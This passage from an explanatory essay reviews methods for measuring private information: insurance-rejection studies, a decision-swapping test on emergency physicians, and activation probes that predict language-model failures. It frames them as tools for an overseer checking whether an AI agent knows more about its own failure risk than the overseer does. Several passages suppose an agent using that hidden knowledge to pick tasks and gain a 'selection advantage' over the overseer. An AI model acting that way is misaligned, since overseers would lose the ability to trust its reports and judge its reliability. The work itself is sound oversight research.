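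Now suppose the applicants only say "low" or "high", and a quarter of each kind give the wrong answer. The people who say "low" are three-quarters 10% risks and one-quarter 30% risks, so 15% of them suffer the loss, compared with 25% of those who say "high". The same calculation now gives 5 points for the first group and zero for the second, an average of 2.5 points. The noise halves this measure of private information and cuts the prediction gap by three-quarters, from 0.01 to 0.0025. Hendren (2013), in *Supplement to "Private Information and Insurance Rejections"*, proves that when beliefs vary continuously, the average calculated from answers cannot exceed the true one.

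That guarantee does not account for sampling error, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction. In a finite sample, even meaningless answers will seem to predict a little, so the estimated average comes out above zero. Hendren therefore tests separately whether the answers predict anything. An overseer with a few hundred tasks would need to do the same.

### Applicants whom insurers reject

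Hendren used the method to explain why insurers reject some applicants instead of charging them more. The data came from surveys between 1993 and 2008 in which older Americans forecast their own chances of entering a nursing home within five years, having health problems that limit work within about ten years, and dying before a given age 10 to 15 years away. Hendren used insurers' internal guidelines to identify which people they would reject. Long-term care insurers, for example, reject everyone over 80 and people who have had a stroke or need help with dressing. Disability insurers reject people with back conditions, and life insurers reject people with cancer.

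The results below control for the features insurers use to set prices. The implicit tax in the last column is a second measure of private information.

| Insurance | Insurers' decision | Share who suffered the loss | Lower bound on the average of m | Implicit tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care | Reject | 22.5% | 3.6 points | 82% |
| Long-term care | Accept | 5.2% | 0.5 points | 16% |
| Disability | Reject | 44.1% | 5.1 points | 66% |
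| Disability | Accept | 11.5% | 2.4 points | 7% |
| Life | Reject | 57.2% | 5.9 points | 42% |
| Life | Accept | 27.3% | 2.5 points | 35% |

The implicit tax is the markup that people would have to accept because riskier people would buy the same policy. It compares prices in terms of odds:

T(p) = [E(P | P ≥ p) / (1 − E(P | P ≥ p))] × [(1 − p) / p]

In the two-type example, a 10% risk has odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. If everyone buys, the average risk is 20%, with odds of 0.25, so T is 2.25 and someone at 10% would pay 125% more than a fair price. The 30% group could still buy a policy priced for them alone, with no markup. Hendren measures a whole market by the lowest markup that anyone faces, leaving out the riskiest fifth of people because there is too little data on them. The rejected groups included a long tail of people at very high risk, so even the lowest markup was large.

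For long-term care, Hendren compares the 82% with earlier research suggesting that most 65-year-olds would not pay a markup above 60%. If so, an insurer that offered coverage to the rejected group would lose money at any price. The comparison is less decisive for disability insurance, where estimates of the markup people would pay range from 46% to 109%.

In all three markets, forecasts clearly predicted losses among people whom insurers reject, but among those they accept, the relationship was never strong enough to rule out chance. The contrast is most convincing for long-term care, where the accepted group had 9,027 observations. For disability it had only 763, too few to detect a modest amount of private information. For life insurance, the implicit taxes for the two groups differ by only 8 points, well within the margin of error. Rejected applicants also have more losses, which leaves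 more room for their risks to differ. The tax estimates, unlike the lower bounds, need extra assumptions about how people round and misstate their beliefs.

The age limit in long-term care insurance provides a further check, because healthy people become ineligible at 80 although nothing else about them has changed. Among people with no medical reason for rejection, their own forecasts began to predict nursing home entry at about that age. The estimates for single years of age are noisy, but the timing fits the idea that insurers stop selling to groups whose members know more about their own risk than insurers do.

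Hendren sums up the problem as there being one way to be healthy and many ways to be sick. Two people with the same medical record after a stroke may face very different futures if one is willing to do physiotherapy and has children who will provide care, while the other has neither advantage. Insurers can rarely verify these differences.

This suggests another reason why Finkelstein and McGarry found no excess of claims among the insured. If private information belongs mostly to people who cannot buy a policy, it has little effect on who buys one. Hendren therefore doubts that cautious buyers are needed to explain the result. Finkelstein and McGarry had found much the same pattern when they excluded people whom insurers tended to reject, although some estimates were no longer statistically significant. Only about 5% of the people whom insurers accept enter a nursing home within five years,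 so neither study could easily detect a small amount of private information among them. Rejections by insurers and cautious buyers may both help explain the lack of excess claims.

An average over all cases can be misleading. If an overseer offers an agent many routine tasks and a few unusual ones, the overall prediction gap might be small even if the agent knew a great deal about the unusual ones. Estimating the gap separately for tasks that the risk model rates as easy and as hard would reveal the difference.

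### Shared and private information

Neither study measured how well people used the facts that they and the insurer both had. Voois, Bago d'Uva and O'Donnell (2026) did so in *Use of Shared and Private Information in Long-Term Care Risk Perceptions*, using forecasts that 5,987 Americans aged 65 to 88 made in 2012 of their chance of entering a nursing home within five years. To exclude short rehabilitation stays, they counted a stay only if it lasted at least 21 nights or ended in death. By that definition, 11.7% entered a nursing home within five years, while the average forecast was 16.5%.

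The applicants' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.139, worse than the 0.103 they would have scored if everyone had answered 11.7%. The tendency to guess too high accounts for only 0.002 of the score, and random variation in the answers accounts for 0.050. The applicants could still have known something useful about their risk, even though they forecast it poorly.

Voois and colleagues instead looked at how well the forecasts separated the people who entered a home from those who did not. The average forecast was 8.6 points higher in the first group. They divided this difference in three steps:

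1. They predicted each person's forecast from facts that an applicant would have to give an insurer, such as age, diagnoses and previous care. These predictions were 5.4 points higher for people who entered a home. This is the shared information that people used.
2. They took what was left of each forecast after subtracting its prediction. These remainders were 3.2 points higher for people who entered. This is the private information.
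3. They predicted entry itself from the same shared facts, with weights estimated from people surveyed in 2006, because nobody in 2012 could have known how the next five years would turn out. These predictions were 14.7 points higher for people who entered. This is how far the shared facts could have separated the groups.

Shared information therefore supplied 5.4 of the 8.6 points by which the forecasts separated the groups (63%), and private information supplied the other 3.2 (37%). People used only 5.4 of the 14.7 points that the shared information could have supplied, which is coincidentally also 37%. Private information made up for about a third of the 9.3 points they missed.

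The signal is weak, so even a 37% share of it improves predictions very little. Adding the private part of the forecasts to a linear model of the shared facts would lower the model's Brier score by only about 0.0002, close to the very small gain that Finkelstein and McGarry found with data from 17 years earlier.

Age was the fact that people underused most. Age and sex together could have separated the groups by 6.7 points, but the forecasts captured only 2.5, and nearly all of the shortfall came from age. People also gave too little weight to their diagnoses. Those with cognitive impairment gave lower forecasts than otherwise similar people, although their risk was higher.

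People in the lowest quarter of scores on a cognitive test left unused 71% of the potential of the shared information, compared with 5% in the top quarter. The 5% figure is very uncertain because few people in the top quarter entered a home. The top quarter also appeared to have more private information, at 8.2 points compared with 3.3 in the bottom quarter.

Some of this apparent misuse may come from trouble with percentages. Many people say "fifty" to mean they do not know. But when Voois and colleagues dropped everyone who gave that answer, the unused share of the potential rose from 63% to 72%, so those answers do not explain the result. Finkelstein and McGarry had found a similar failure with facts that insurers did not have. Preventive care predicted nursing home entry even among people with the same forecast, so people had not fully accounted for their own habits.

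An AI agent could make the same mistake. Take the coding agent with 400 bug fixes, 100 in each combination of length and warning, and suppose it gives these forecasts of failure:

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Short fix | Forecast 30%, actual 10% | Forecast 50%, actual 30% |
| Long fix | Forecast 40%, actual 60% | Forecast 60%, actual 80% |

The agent correctly raises its forecast by 20 points for the warning, but it raises it by only 10 points for a long fix, when the true difference is 50. Its forecasts average 9.1 points higher for fixes that fail than for those that succeed. Length contributes 5.1 of these points, a fifth of the 25.3 it could have contributed, and the warning contributes the other 4.0.

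The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.215, worse than the risk model's 0.185. But a model that combines length with the forecasts scores 0.175, because within each length the warning can be worked out exactly from the forecasts. An overseer who compared only the first two scores might wrongly conclude that the agent had no information to hide.

The agent's mistake does not protect the overseer either. If the agent accepts the 200 fixes with its lowest forecasts, 30% and 40%, it accepts exactly the fixes without a warning and gets the full ten-point selection advantage. An agent that weighted length correctly would instead accept all the short fixes and gain no selection advantage.

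## Emergency physicians and a bleeding risk score

The insurance studies used regressions, so their results depend partly on the formula chosen for the recorded facts. Alur and colleagues designed ExpertTest, a test that needs no such formula, and tried it on emergency physicians.

When a patient arrives at a hospital bleeding from the stomach or bowel, an emergency physician has to decide whether to admit them or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score is a standard aid for this decision. It uses nine inputs: blood urea nitrogen (a waste product in the blood), haemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, black stools, fainting and sex. The total runs from 0 to 23, and guidelines advise that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. A physician can also learn things the score leaves out, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding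 more likely.

Here the nine inputs are the adjustment features X, the physician's decision is the signal S, and the outcome Y is whether the patient turned out to need hospital care.

### How accurate the physicians were

The data covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Alur and colleagues counted an adverse outcome if a patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned with bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome, and physicians admitted 86% of all patients.

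If each admission counts as a prediction of an adverse outcome, the physicians were right 55% of the time. The table compares them with rules for admitting everyone above a given score.

| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with an adverse outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
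| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The most accurate threshold was right 79% of the time, but it would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who had an adverse outcome. Physicians avoid that mistake by admitting many patients unnecessarily, so part of the difference in accuracy comes from their caution. They did slightly better than the rule that also caught 99% of adverse outcomes. These figures don't show whether the physicians knew anything beyond the nine inputs.

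### Swapping decisions between matching patients

The null hypothesis, Y ⟂ S | X, is that the physician's decision is unrelated to the outcome among patients with the same nine inputs.

Suppose two patients, Anna and Ben, have identical inputs to the risk score. The physician admits Anna and sends Ben home. Anna then needs an urgent procedure and Ben recovers, so both decisions were correct. Had the physician sent Anna home and admitted Ben, both decisions would have been wrong.

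Under the null hypothesis, the two arrangements were equally likely. Let p be the chance of an adverse outcome for patients with these inputs, and s the chance that a physician admits them. If decisions and outcomes are unrelated, the probability of what happened is

p × s × (1 − p) × (1 − s)

and the probability of the swapped version is

p × (1 − s) × (1 − p) × s

Both probabilities are products of the same four numbers, so a physician who knew nothing beyond the inputs would be right about both patients as often as wrong about both. A physician could get one pair right by luck, but luck alone should not give physicians a consistent advantage over many pairs.

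ExpertTest applies this idea to a whole dataset:

1. Pair up patients whose inputs match as closely as possible, using each patient only once.
2. Count the errors in the physicians' real decisions.
3. Flip a coin for each pair, swap the two decisions if it lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the coin flips 1,000 times.
5. Find the share of the 1,000 repeats that had fewer errors than the real decisions, breaking ties at random. This share is, in effect, the p-value.

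Most swaps leave the error count unchanged, because the physician made the same decision for both patients or both had the same outcome. Among 1,000 pairs with identical inputs, a swap would have raised the error count in 42 pairs and lowered it in 2. Under the null hypothesis, those 44 pairs should split about evenly, and the probability of a split at least this favourable to the physicians is about 1 in 18 billion. Alur and colleagues reported a p-value below 0.001 because 1,000 repeats cannot establish a smaller one.

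The physicians' caution does not affect this result. Every swap that changes the number of errors either adds one missed case and one unnecessary admission or removes one of each, so the result is the same however a hospital weighs the two errors. Although the physicians were right only 55% of the time, they had information that could improve any formula based on the nine inputs, including the one that was right 79% of the time.

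The score converts some inputs into broad bands, so a physician who looked at the exact haemoglobin level could predict better than the banded inputs allow, even without private information. Alur and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the exact values of the four measurements. No two patients now matched perfectly, but in the 1,000 closest pairs, 36 swaps raised the error count and 6 lowered it. The broad bands seem unlikely to explain the main result.

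### How much the physicians knew

A p-value can be small because there is a lot of data, even if the physicians knew little. The physicians' knowledge was the same in two tests of different sizes. With 100 identical pairs, 5 swaps raised the error count and 1 lowered it, for a p-value of 0.061. With 250 pairs, the counts were 12 and 1, and the p-value fell to 0.003.

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) estimated how much the physicians' decisions improve predictions by building a predictor on 2,893 of the patients and testing it on the other 724. Its average squared error was 0.1442 without the decisions and 0.1362 with them. A fall of 0.008 would give somebody who chose half of the patients a selection advantage of up to nine percentage points. But the 95% intervals for the two errors overlapped heavily, so the researchers did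 not treat the fall as a real improvement. Comparing the two predictions patient by patient might have given a clearer answer, because both were tested on the same people.

The swap counts also give a rough minimum for the prediction gap. The same researchers prove that adding the decision to the best prediction from X lowers the squared error by at least four times the square of the covariance between decision and outcome. Covariance measures how strongly two things vary together, and it averages (42 − 2) / 2,000 = 0.02 in the 1,000 identical pairs. The gap for those patients is therefore at least about 4 × 0.02² = 0.0016, before allowing for sampling error. For someone who accepts half of the cases, this gap corresponds to a limit of four points.

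### Why good matches are hard to find

The test can give false alarms when the patients in a pair are not well matched. If one patient is visibly sicker, the physician is more likely to admit that patient, who is also more likely to have an adverse outcome. Swapping the two decisions then tends to add errors even if the physician used only the recorded inputs.

Alur and colleagues simulated an extreme case. The outcome was the sum of three recorded features plus noise, and the forecast was the same sum plus separate noise, so the forecaster had no private information. When they forced all 500 cases into 250 pairs, the test wrongly detected private information in all 50 simulations.

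Using only the closest pairs helps, but good matches become scarce as the number of features grows. With nine continuous features, halving the typical distance between paired cases takes roughly 2⁹ = 512 times as many cases. Even though the score groups its inputs into broad bands, the 2,893 patients fell into 669 groups with identical inputs, most with only a few members. This was enough data to detect that the physicians had information the score lacked overall, but not to identify which patients they knew more about.

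The 2024 study therefore grouped patients by predicted risk instead. The researchers built the predictor so that no decision tree with at most three questions about each patient could predict outcomes much better than it did within a group. Physicians' decisions still tracked outcomes within some of the seven resulting groups, but not in the riskiest one, where physicians admitted every patient.

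This method has enough patients in each group, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that physicians add something to simple decision trees. A more complex algorithm might find the same information in the nine inputs. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) describes radiologists who saw only the chest X-rays that the algorithms also had. They did not consistently beat the algorithms on average, but their readings could still refine the algorithms' predictions.

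### When the decision changes the outcome

ExpertTest assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome, which is only partly true in a hospital. An urgent procedure counts as an adverse outcome, and only patients in hospital can receive one, so admitting a patient can make that outcome more likely. This problem is smaller here because a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides whether to operate, and because the data include patients who went home and came back. But discharged patients who later went to a hospital outside the system count as correct discharges, which makes the physicians look better informed than they were.

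The problem is greater when experts are trying to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to college advisors at Georgia State University, whose software flagged students at risk. The study replaced the physician's decision with whether an advisor had taken a particular action with a student that semester, such as correcting the student's class schedule. The outcome was either a grade average of at least 3.5 or enrolment the next term.

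They tested 20 types of action using records of 424 students and 3,507 meetings. They also ran each test in both directions, because advisors may direct help to students in trouble, and those students may get low grades even if the help works. After correction for the number of tests, five types of action predicted outcomes among similar students:

- Developing a degree plan went with high grades.
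- Recommending a schedule went with enrolment the next term.
- Telling students to make an appointment, correcting their schedules and warning them about their progress went with lower grades.

These five types made up 67% of the actions the advisors logged. Schechtman and colleagues found no significant relationship between actions from the first year and outcomes after four years.

The 67% does not estimate how often advisors used private information. Schechtman and colleagues prove that no one can establish from data on features, actions and outcomes alone that an action was well targeted, because the action might have caused the outcome directly. A student who asks for next term's schedule probably also plans to enrol, whatever the advisor recommends. The advisors' notes did show that they sometimes used facts missing from the records. For example, one advisor chose classrooms close together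 for a student whose health condition made walking difficult.

The choice of X is another weakness. Schechtman and colleagues matched students on information from enrollment, such as high-school grades and test scores, but not on their later college grades. An advisor who only reacted to last term's bad grades could therefore appear to have private information, even though the university had those grades on file.

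### Replacing the decision with stated confidence

To run the test on an AI model, an overseer can replace the physician's decision with the model's forecast, made before each task, of its chance of failing. The overseer then adjusts for task features, such as type and length, instead of the nine medical inputs, and the outcome is whether the attempt fails. Unlike an admission or an advisor's action, a forecast need not affect the outcome if the overseer collects it in a separate session and has the model attempt every task, including those with a high forecast chance of failure.

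A stated probability is not simply right or wrong, so the overseer compares squared errors instead of counting mistakes. Suppose a model gives one long bug fix an 80% chance of failure and another a 60% chance. The first attempt fails and the second succeeds. The squared errors add up to 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. If the forecasts are swapped, they add up to 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.80. In general, for forecasts s₁ and s₂ and outcomes y₁ and y₂, a swap changes the total by

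2 × (s₁ − s₂) × (y₁ − y₂)

Only the difference between the two forecasts matters. If the model were overconfident and its forecasts were 50% and 30% instead, the swap would still add 0.40. The overseer therefore doesn't need to correct a constant bias before running the test. A probe score or a sampled pass rate could replace the stated confidence, as long as higher values mean a higher risk of failure. If the scale ran the other way, the test would miss the information unless the overseer also ran the test in reverse, as Schechtman and colleagues did.

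Probabilities also make more pairs useful. With yes-or-no decisions, only 44 of the 1,000 pairs of patients could affect the result. With probabilities, a pair of attempts counts whenever one fails, the other succeeds and their forecasts differ. Alur and colleagues simulated yes-or-no forecasts in which every pair could affect the result. With 150 pairs, the test had about an 80% chance of detecting a forecaster who was right in 60% of them. With 25 pairs, the forecaster had to be right in about 75% for the same chance of detection.

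The overseer still has to match tasks closely on length. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), language models tended to be less confident on longer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.19 on the study's standard tasks. If a coding model is less confident about longer fixes and also fails them more often, pairing a 30-minute fix with a three-hour one could produce a false alarm.

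## Probes that read a model before it answers

Asking a model is not the only way to get a forecast from it. An overseer with access to its activations can train a question-only probe, which predicts failure before the model has written a word. Training takes four steps:

1. Save each layer's activations at the last token of the prompt, and label each question by whether the model then answers it correctly. The model processes text from left to right, so the activations there can reflect the whole question.
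2. Fit a linear classifier to one layer's activations on some of the questions. It gives each activation a weight and adds up the weighted values to get a score.
3. Do this for several layers, and keep the layer whose classifier does best on questions it was not trained on.
4. Test that classifier on further questions that played no part in steps 2 and 3.

The last step matters because the score used to pick the best of many classifiers overstates how well it works. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried probes at every layer and several token positions of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best probe for the model's medium reasoning setting had an AUROC of 0.921 on the questions used to choose it and 0.629 on new ones.

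### Trivia questions and a text classifier

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large general-knowledge set, to choose a layer for each model, and trained and tested the probe on the rest. They then applied the same probe, without retraining, to five other sets, which covered the birth years of notable people, the countries that cities are in, Olympic gold medals, simple arithmetic, and math word problems (GSM8K).

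They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100%, and with a classifier that received only the question's text, which an OpenAI embedding model had converted into 3,072 numbers. The classifier was trained on the same record of right and wrong answers as the probe but had no access to the model's activations, so an overseer could build one too. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models. All the trained predictors learned from TriviaQA.

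| Test questions | Probe | Text, logistic regression | Text, boosted decision trees | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.61–0.67 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.59 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.38–0.51 | 0.50–0.91 |
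| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the boosted trees beat the probe for all six models, by 0.03 to 0.11. But on questions about people and cities, the probe beat every alternative for every model. It also led for five of the six models on medals and on arithmetic. The exception in arithmetic was the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated confidence reached 0.91.

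Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about the model's own abilities that the question's text does not. They suggest that the text classifier learned patterns peculiar to TriviaQA. That may be right, but an overseer usually has past results for the kind of task being judged and would train the text classifier on those. The relevant comparison is then the TriviaQA row, where the text classifier outperforms the probe. The study did not test how well a text classifier trained on the city questions would predict failures on them. In arithmetic, the trivia-trained text classifier was often worse than guessing, so the probe's large lead there is weak evidence of how well a suitable text classifier could do.

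The TriviaQA comparison also favored the boosted trees in one respect. They can fit much more complicated patterns than the probe, which was a single direction in the activations, chosen for simplicity. A more flexible probe might have narrowed the gap.

Training such a probe takes little data. A probe trained on 160 trivia questions worked fairly well, and one trained on 2,560 did as well as one trained on all 48,540.

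The trivia probe performed near chance on GSM8K, but the activations may still contain information about mathematical failures. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probe on GSM8K itself, its accuracy was 65 to 67%, compared with about 50% for the trivia probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested them on GSM8K. The AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.73 in six of seven model settings, and 0.52 in the seventh. An overseer would therefore need to train a probe on tasks similar to the ones it will be used for.

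### Adding a difficulty category

A classifier given only a question's wording may not detect that the question is obscure. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) built a set of 784 questions in three categories: well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ended. Some baseline classifiers received each question's subject and category as well as features of its wording.

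Compared with those baselines, the probe added little for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. The probe's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points above the strongest baseline on all questions and 2.5 points below it on the obscure ones. Both differences are smaller than the variation between test folds.

The probe on Llama 3.2 3B, however, beat the strongest baseline by 21 to 25 points on two other sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. Kazei suggests this may be because Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. The published descriptions of Qwen3 and Gemma, the other models in the study, mention no such step. If that explanation is right, training a model to recognise its own limits may also give it private information.

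However, the Llama baselines were probably weak, because Kazei had only 800 questions from each set and a classifier that counts words cannot learn much from so few. In the TriviaQA comparison above, which included a related model, Llama 3.1 8B, the text classifier had tens of thousands of training questions. There the boosted trees scored 0.90 and the probe 0.80.

Refusals could also inflate a probe's measured performance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and those answers had the lowest probe scores. A probe might therefore do well mainly by predicting when the model will decline to answer. This was a minor factor for Llama in Kazei's study, where the probe kept about 83% of its lead when refusals were left out of the test.

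### Human difficulty and model difficulty

Mathematics competitions offer a better adjustment feature than a rough category because thousands of students have already attempted the problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). Each has a difficulty rating from item response theory, which estimates how hard a problem is from the results of students of differing ability. The researchers also measured each model's success rate, which is its sampled pass rate on the same problems.

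They then trained separate probes on the same activations, one to predict the human rating and one to predict the model's success rate. For comparison, they also predicted each of these from question length and from TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means the predictor ordered the problems correctly and 0 means its order was unrelated to the correct one.

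| Model | Human rating, from probe | Success rate, from probe | Success rate, from word counts | Success rate, from length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

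So the activations were a better guide to how hard students find a problem than to how often the model itself would solve it. An earlier study, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025), found a similar contrast across 60 models. The best probe had a rank correlation of 0.88 with human difficulty ratings of AMC problems, but 0.58 with ratings of GSM8K problems based on language models' results. The two sets of ratings covered different problems, so the contrast could have come from the problems themselves. Using the same problems for both measures rules out that explanation.

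Noise may account for part of the remaining difference. GPT-OSS-20B's success rates are rough estimates based on five attempts per problem, and no probe can predict their random error. But the two Qwen models had 50 attempts per problem, and their probes still did much worse on success rates than on human ratings.

At the low reasoning setting, the probe's predictions for GPT-OSS-20B had a rank correlation of about 0.65 with the human difficulty ratings. A probe trained to predict failure may therefore get much of its accuracy from how hard a problem looks in general, which an overseer can already learn from human ratings.

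The probes also beat length and word counts at predicting simple success or failure. On MATH, where success meant that the most common of five answers was correct, the AUROC was about 0.84 for the two Qwen models' probes, 0.77 for word counts and 0.69 for length. The leads were smaller on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where success meant that at least one of five programs passed all the tests. The probe led word counts there by 0.03 to 0.06 in five of six model settings and trailed by 0.02 in the other.

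### Longer reasoning

GPT-OSS-20B can reason briefly or at length before it answers. Moving from the low to the high setting raised its accuracy on MATH from 86.6% to 92.0%, but lowered the probe's average AUROC over three sets of problems from 0.78 to 0.64. Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that long reasoning makes a model's chance of success harder to read in advance. The separate results give a less clear picture:

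| Problems | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

There was no decline on MATH. About four-fifths of the fall in the average comes from the AIME, which has only 30 problems in the test. At the high setting the model solved 28 of them, so the 0.38 depends on where the probe happened to rank the two failures.

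The AMC problems are better evidence because there are many more of them. On these, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69, and its rank correlation with the success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40. But word counts also became less accurate predictors. The probe's lead over them in rank correlation was 0.16 at the low setting, 0.19 at medium and 0.15 at high. So whatever made success harder to predict affected both, and the probe kept its advantage.

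One possible cause is that the model got better at the AMC problems, with its accuracy rising from 60% to 84%. With only five attempts at each, many problems would then have a success rate at or near 100%, and their order would be largely luck.

Human ratings also matched the model's own pattern of success less closely, and their rank correlation with the probe's predictions fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. The model still wrote longer reasoning for problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them. A risk model based on human difficulty ratings may therefore need refitting or new features when an agent is allowed to reason for longer.

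### What beating a baseline shows

Length and word counts make a weak risk model. They leave out the topic, the number of steps in a solution, how well known the necessary facts are, and how well people did on the same problem. A probe that beats them may only be detecting something that a better-informed overseer would have recorded. Even the text classifier in the trivia study had no measure of human difficulty. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found in *Masked by Consensus* that another AI model's activations can also be a strong baseline.

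Neither of the two main studies combined human difficulty ratings and the probe in one predictor. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had no human ratings. Lugoloobi and colleagues had them, but compared them with the probe as separate predictors. At every reasoning setting, the probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures on the AMC problems better than the human ratings did.

At its best, a predictor that uses both the ratings and the probe must do at least as well as the probe alone, because it can give the ratings no weight. So if the probe alone beats the ratings alone, the combination must too, provided that each predictor fits the data well. The probe therefore contains information that the ratings lack. This comparison does not show how much the probe would add to a risk model that also includes topic and wording.

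Even though the probe was less accurate than the text classifier on TriviaQA, it could still have corrected some of the classifier's mistakes. Testing this would require fitting a model that uses both.

### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues developed a method for this, called conditional probing. It trains one classifier on the baseline features and another on the baseline features and the activations together. The result is

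gain = score(X and S) − score(X)

where X is the baseline and S is the activations. The more common calculation is score(S) − score(X), which penalises the activations for lacking anything the baseline has. With squared error as the score, the gain estimates the prediction gap that would remain after refitting the risk model on X, because the method trains the baseline afresh.

Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with parts of speech. Most English words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a list of words with their usual labels is right most of the time. Suppose a model's activations held only the exceptions, such as the places where "run" is a noun. The activations would predict parts of speech badly by themselves, so subtracting the list's score from theirs would make them look worthless, even though they would correct the list's errors when combined with it.

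An AI model might carry the same kind of information about mathematics problems. Suppose humans rate 100 problems easy and 100 hard. A model fails 10% of 80 easy problems and 90% of 80 hard ones. It fails 90% of the other 20 easy problems, which use a method it handles badly, and only 10% of the other 20 hard problems, which use a method it handles well. A probe detects only these 40 exceptions. Its output is "harder than rated" for the 20 easy exceptions, "easier than rated" for the 20 hard ones, and "as rated" for the remaining 160 problems.

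| Predictor | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating alone | 0.74 | 0.192 |
| Probe alone | 0.64 | 0.218 |
| Rating and probe | 0.90 | 0.090 |

Scored separately, the probe has an AUROC 0.10 lower than the rating's, and its Brier score is also worse. Yet adding the probe to the rating raises the AUROC by 0.16 and lowers the Brier score by 0.102. An agent could use that added information to choose 100 problems, made up of the 80 ordinary easy ones and the 20 that are rated hard but are easier than their rating. It would fail 10 of them, while a risk model based on the rating would predict about 36 failures, so the selection advantage would be nearly 26 percentage points.

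The combined classifier must also be able to use the probe's information. If the probe flagged exceptions without indicating whether their risk was higher or lower, a linear classifier would gain nothing from the flag. Exceptions have a higher risk among easy problems and a lower risk among hard ones, and in this example the two effects cancel out. A decision tree would benefit from the flag because it can treat easy and hard problems separately. A gain of zero from a linear classifier therefore rules out only information that a linear classifier can use.

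Hewitt and colleagues tested both methods on real activations, measuring how much the activations reveal about parts of speech beyond what the words themselves reveal. For the upper layer of ELMo, an early language model, subtraction gave 0.16 bits and conditional probing gave 0.20. In another model, RoBERTa, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers when measured by subtraction, but conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the words was fading.

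Adding thousands of activations to a handful of features can make a classifier overfit and score worse than the baseline. Kazei limited this risk by reducing the activations to 16 numbers before fitting the probe. But Kazei then subtracted separate scores for the probe and the baseline, so the small differences for Qwen3-1.7B do not show that its activations would add nothing to the baseline.

### Dividing by the headroom

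A gain can also be small because there was little left to predict. Garg compares it with the headroom, which is the difference between the baseline's score and the best score possible from all the available input:

share of headroom = (score(X and S) − score(X)) / (best possible score − score(X))

Garg tested this on small models trained to combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. To do this well, a model has to infer how much the true effects differ between studies. Garg then changed the data so that random error hid more of those differences. The gain from the activations, measured as the share of variance explained, fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the activations still supplied about 95% of it. The smaller gain therefore doesn't show that the models had become worse at representing how much the effects differ.

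Something similar could explain why probe scores fall as GPT-OSS-20B reasons for longer, but Lugoloobi and colleagues did not measure the headroom, so we cannot tell from their results whether it does.

The best possible score is usually unknown for a language model. Garg sets it to 1 in most of those cases, which can only understate the share of the headroom. The share also becomes unstable when the baseline is already very good. One published probe identified the gender of a chatbot's user with 94% accuracy, while a classifier given only the text of the conversation reached 92%, a two-point difference that is 27% of the headroom. For the user's level of education, the probe was one point behind the text classifier, and its share was −24%.

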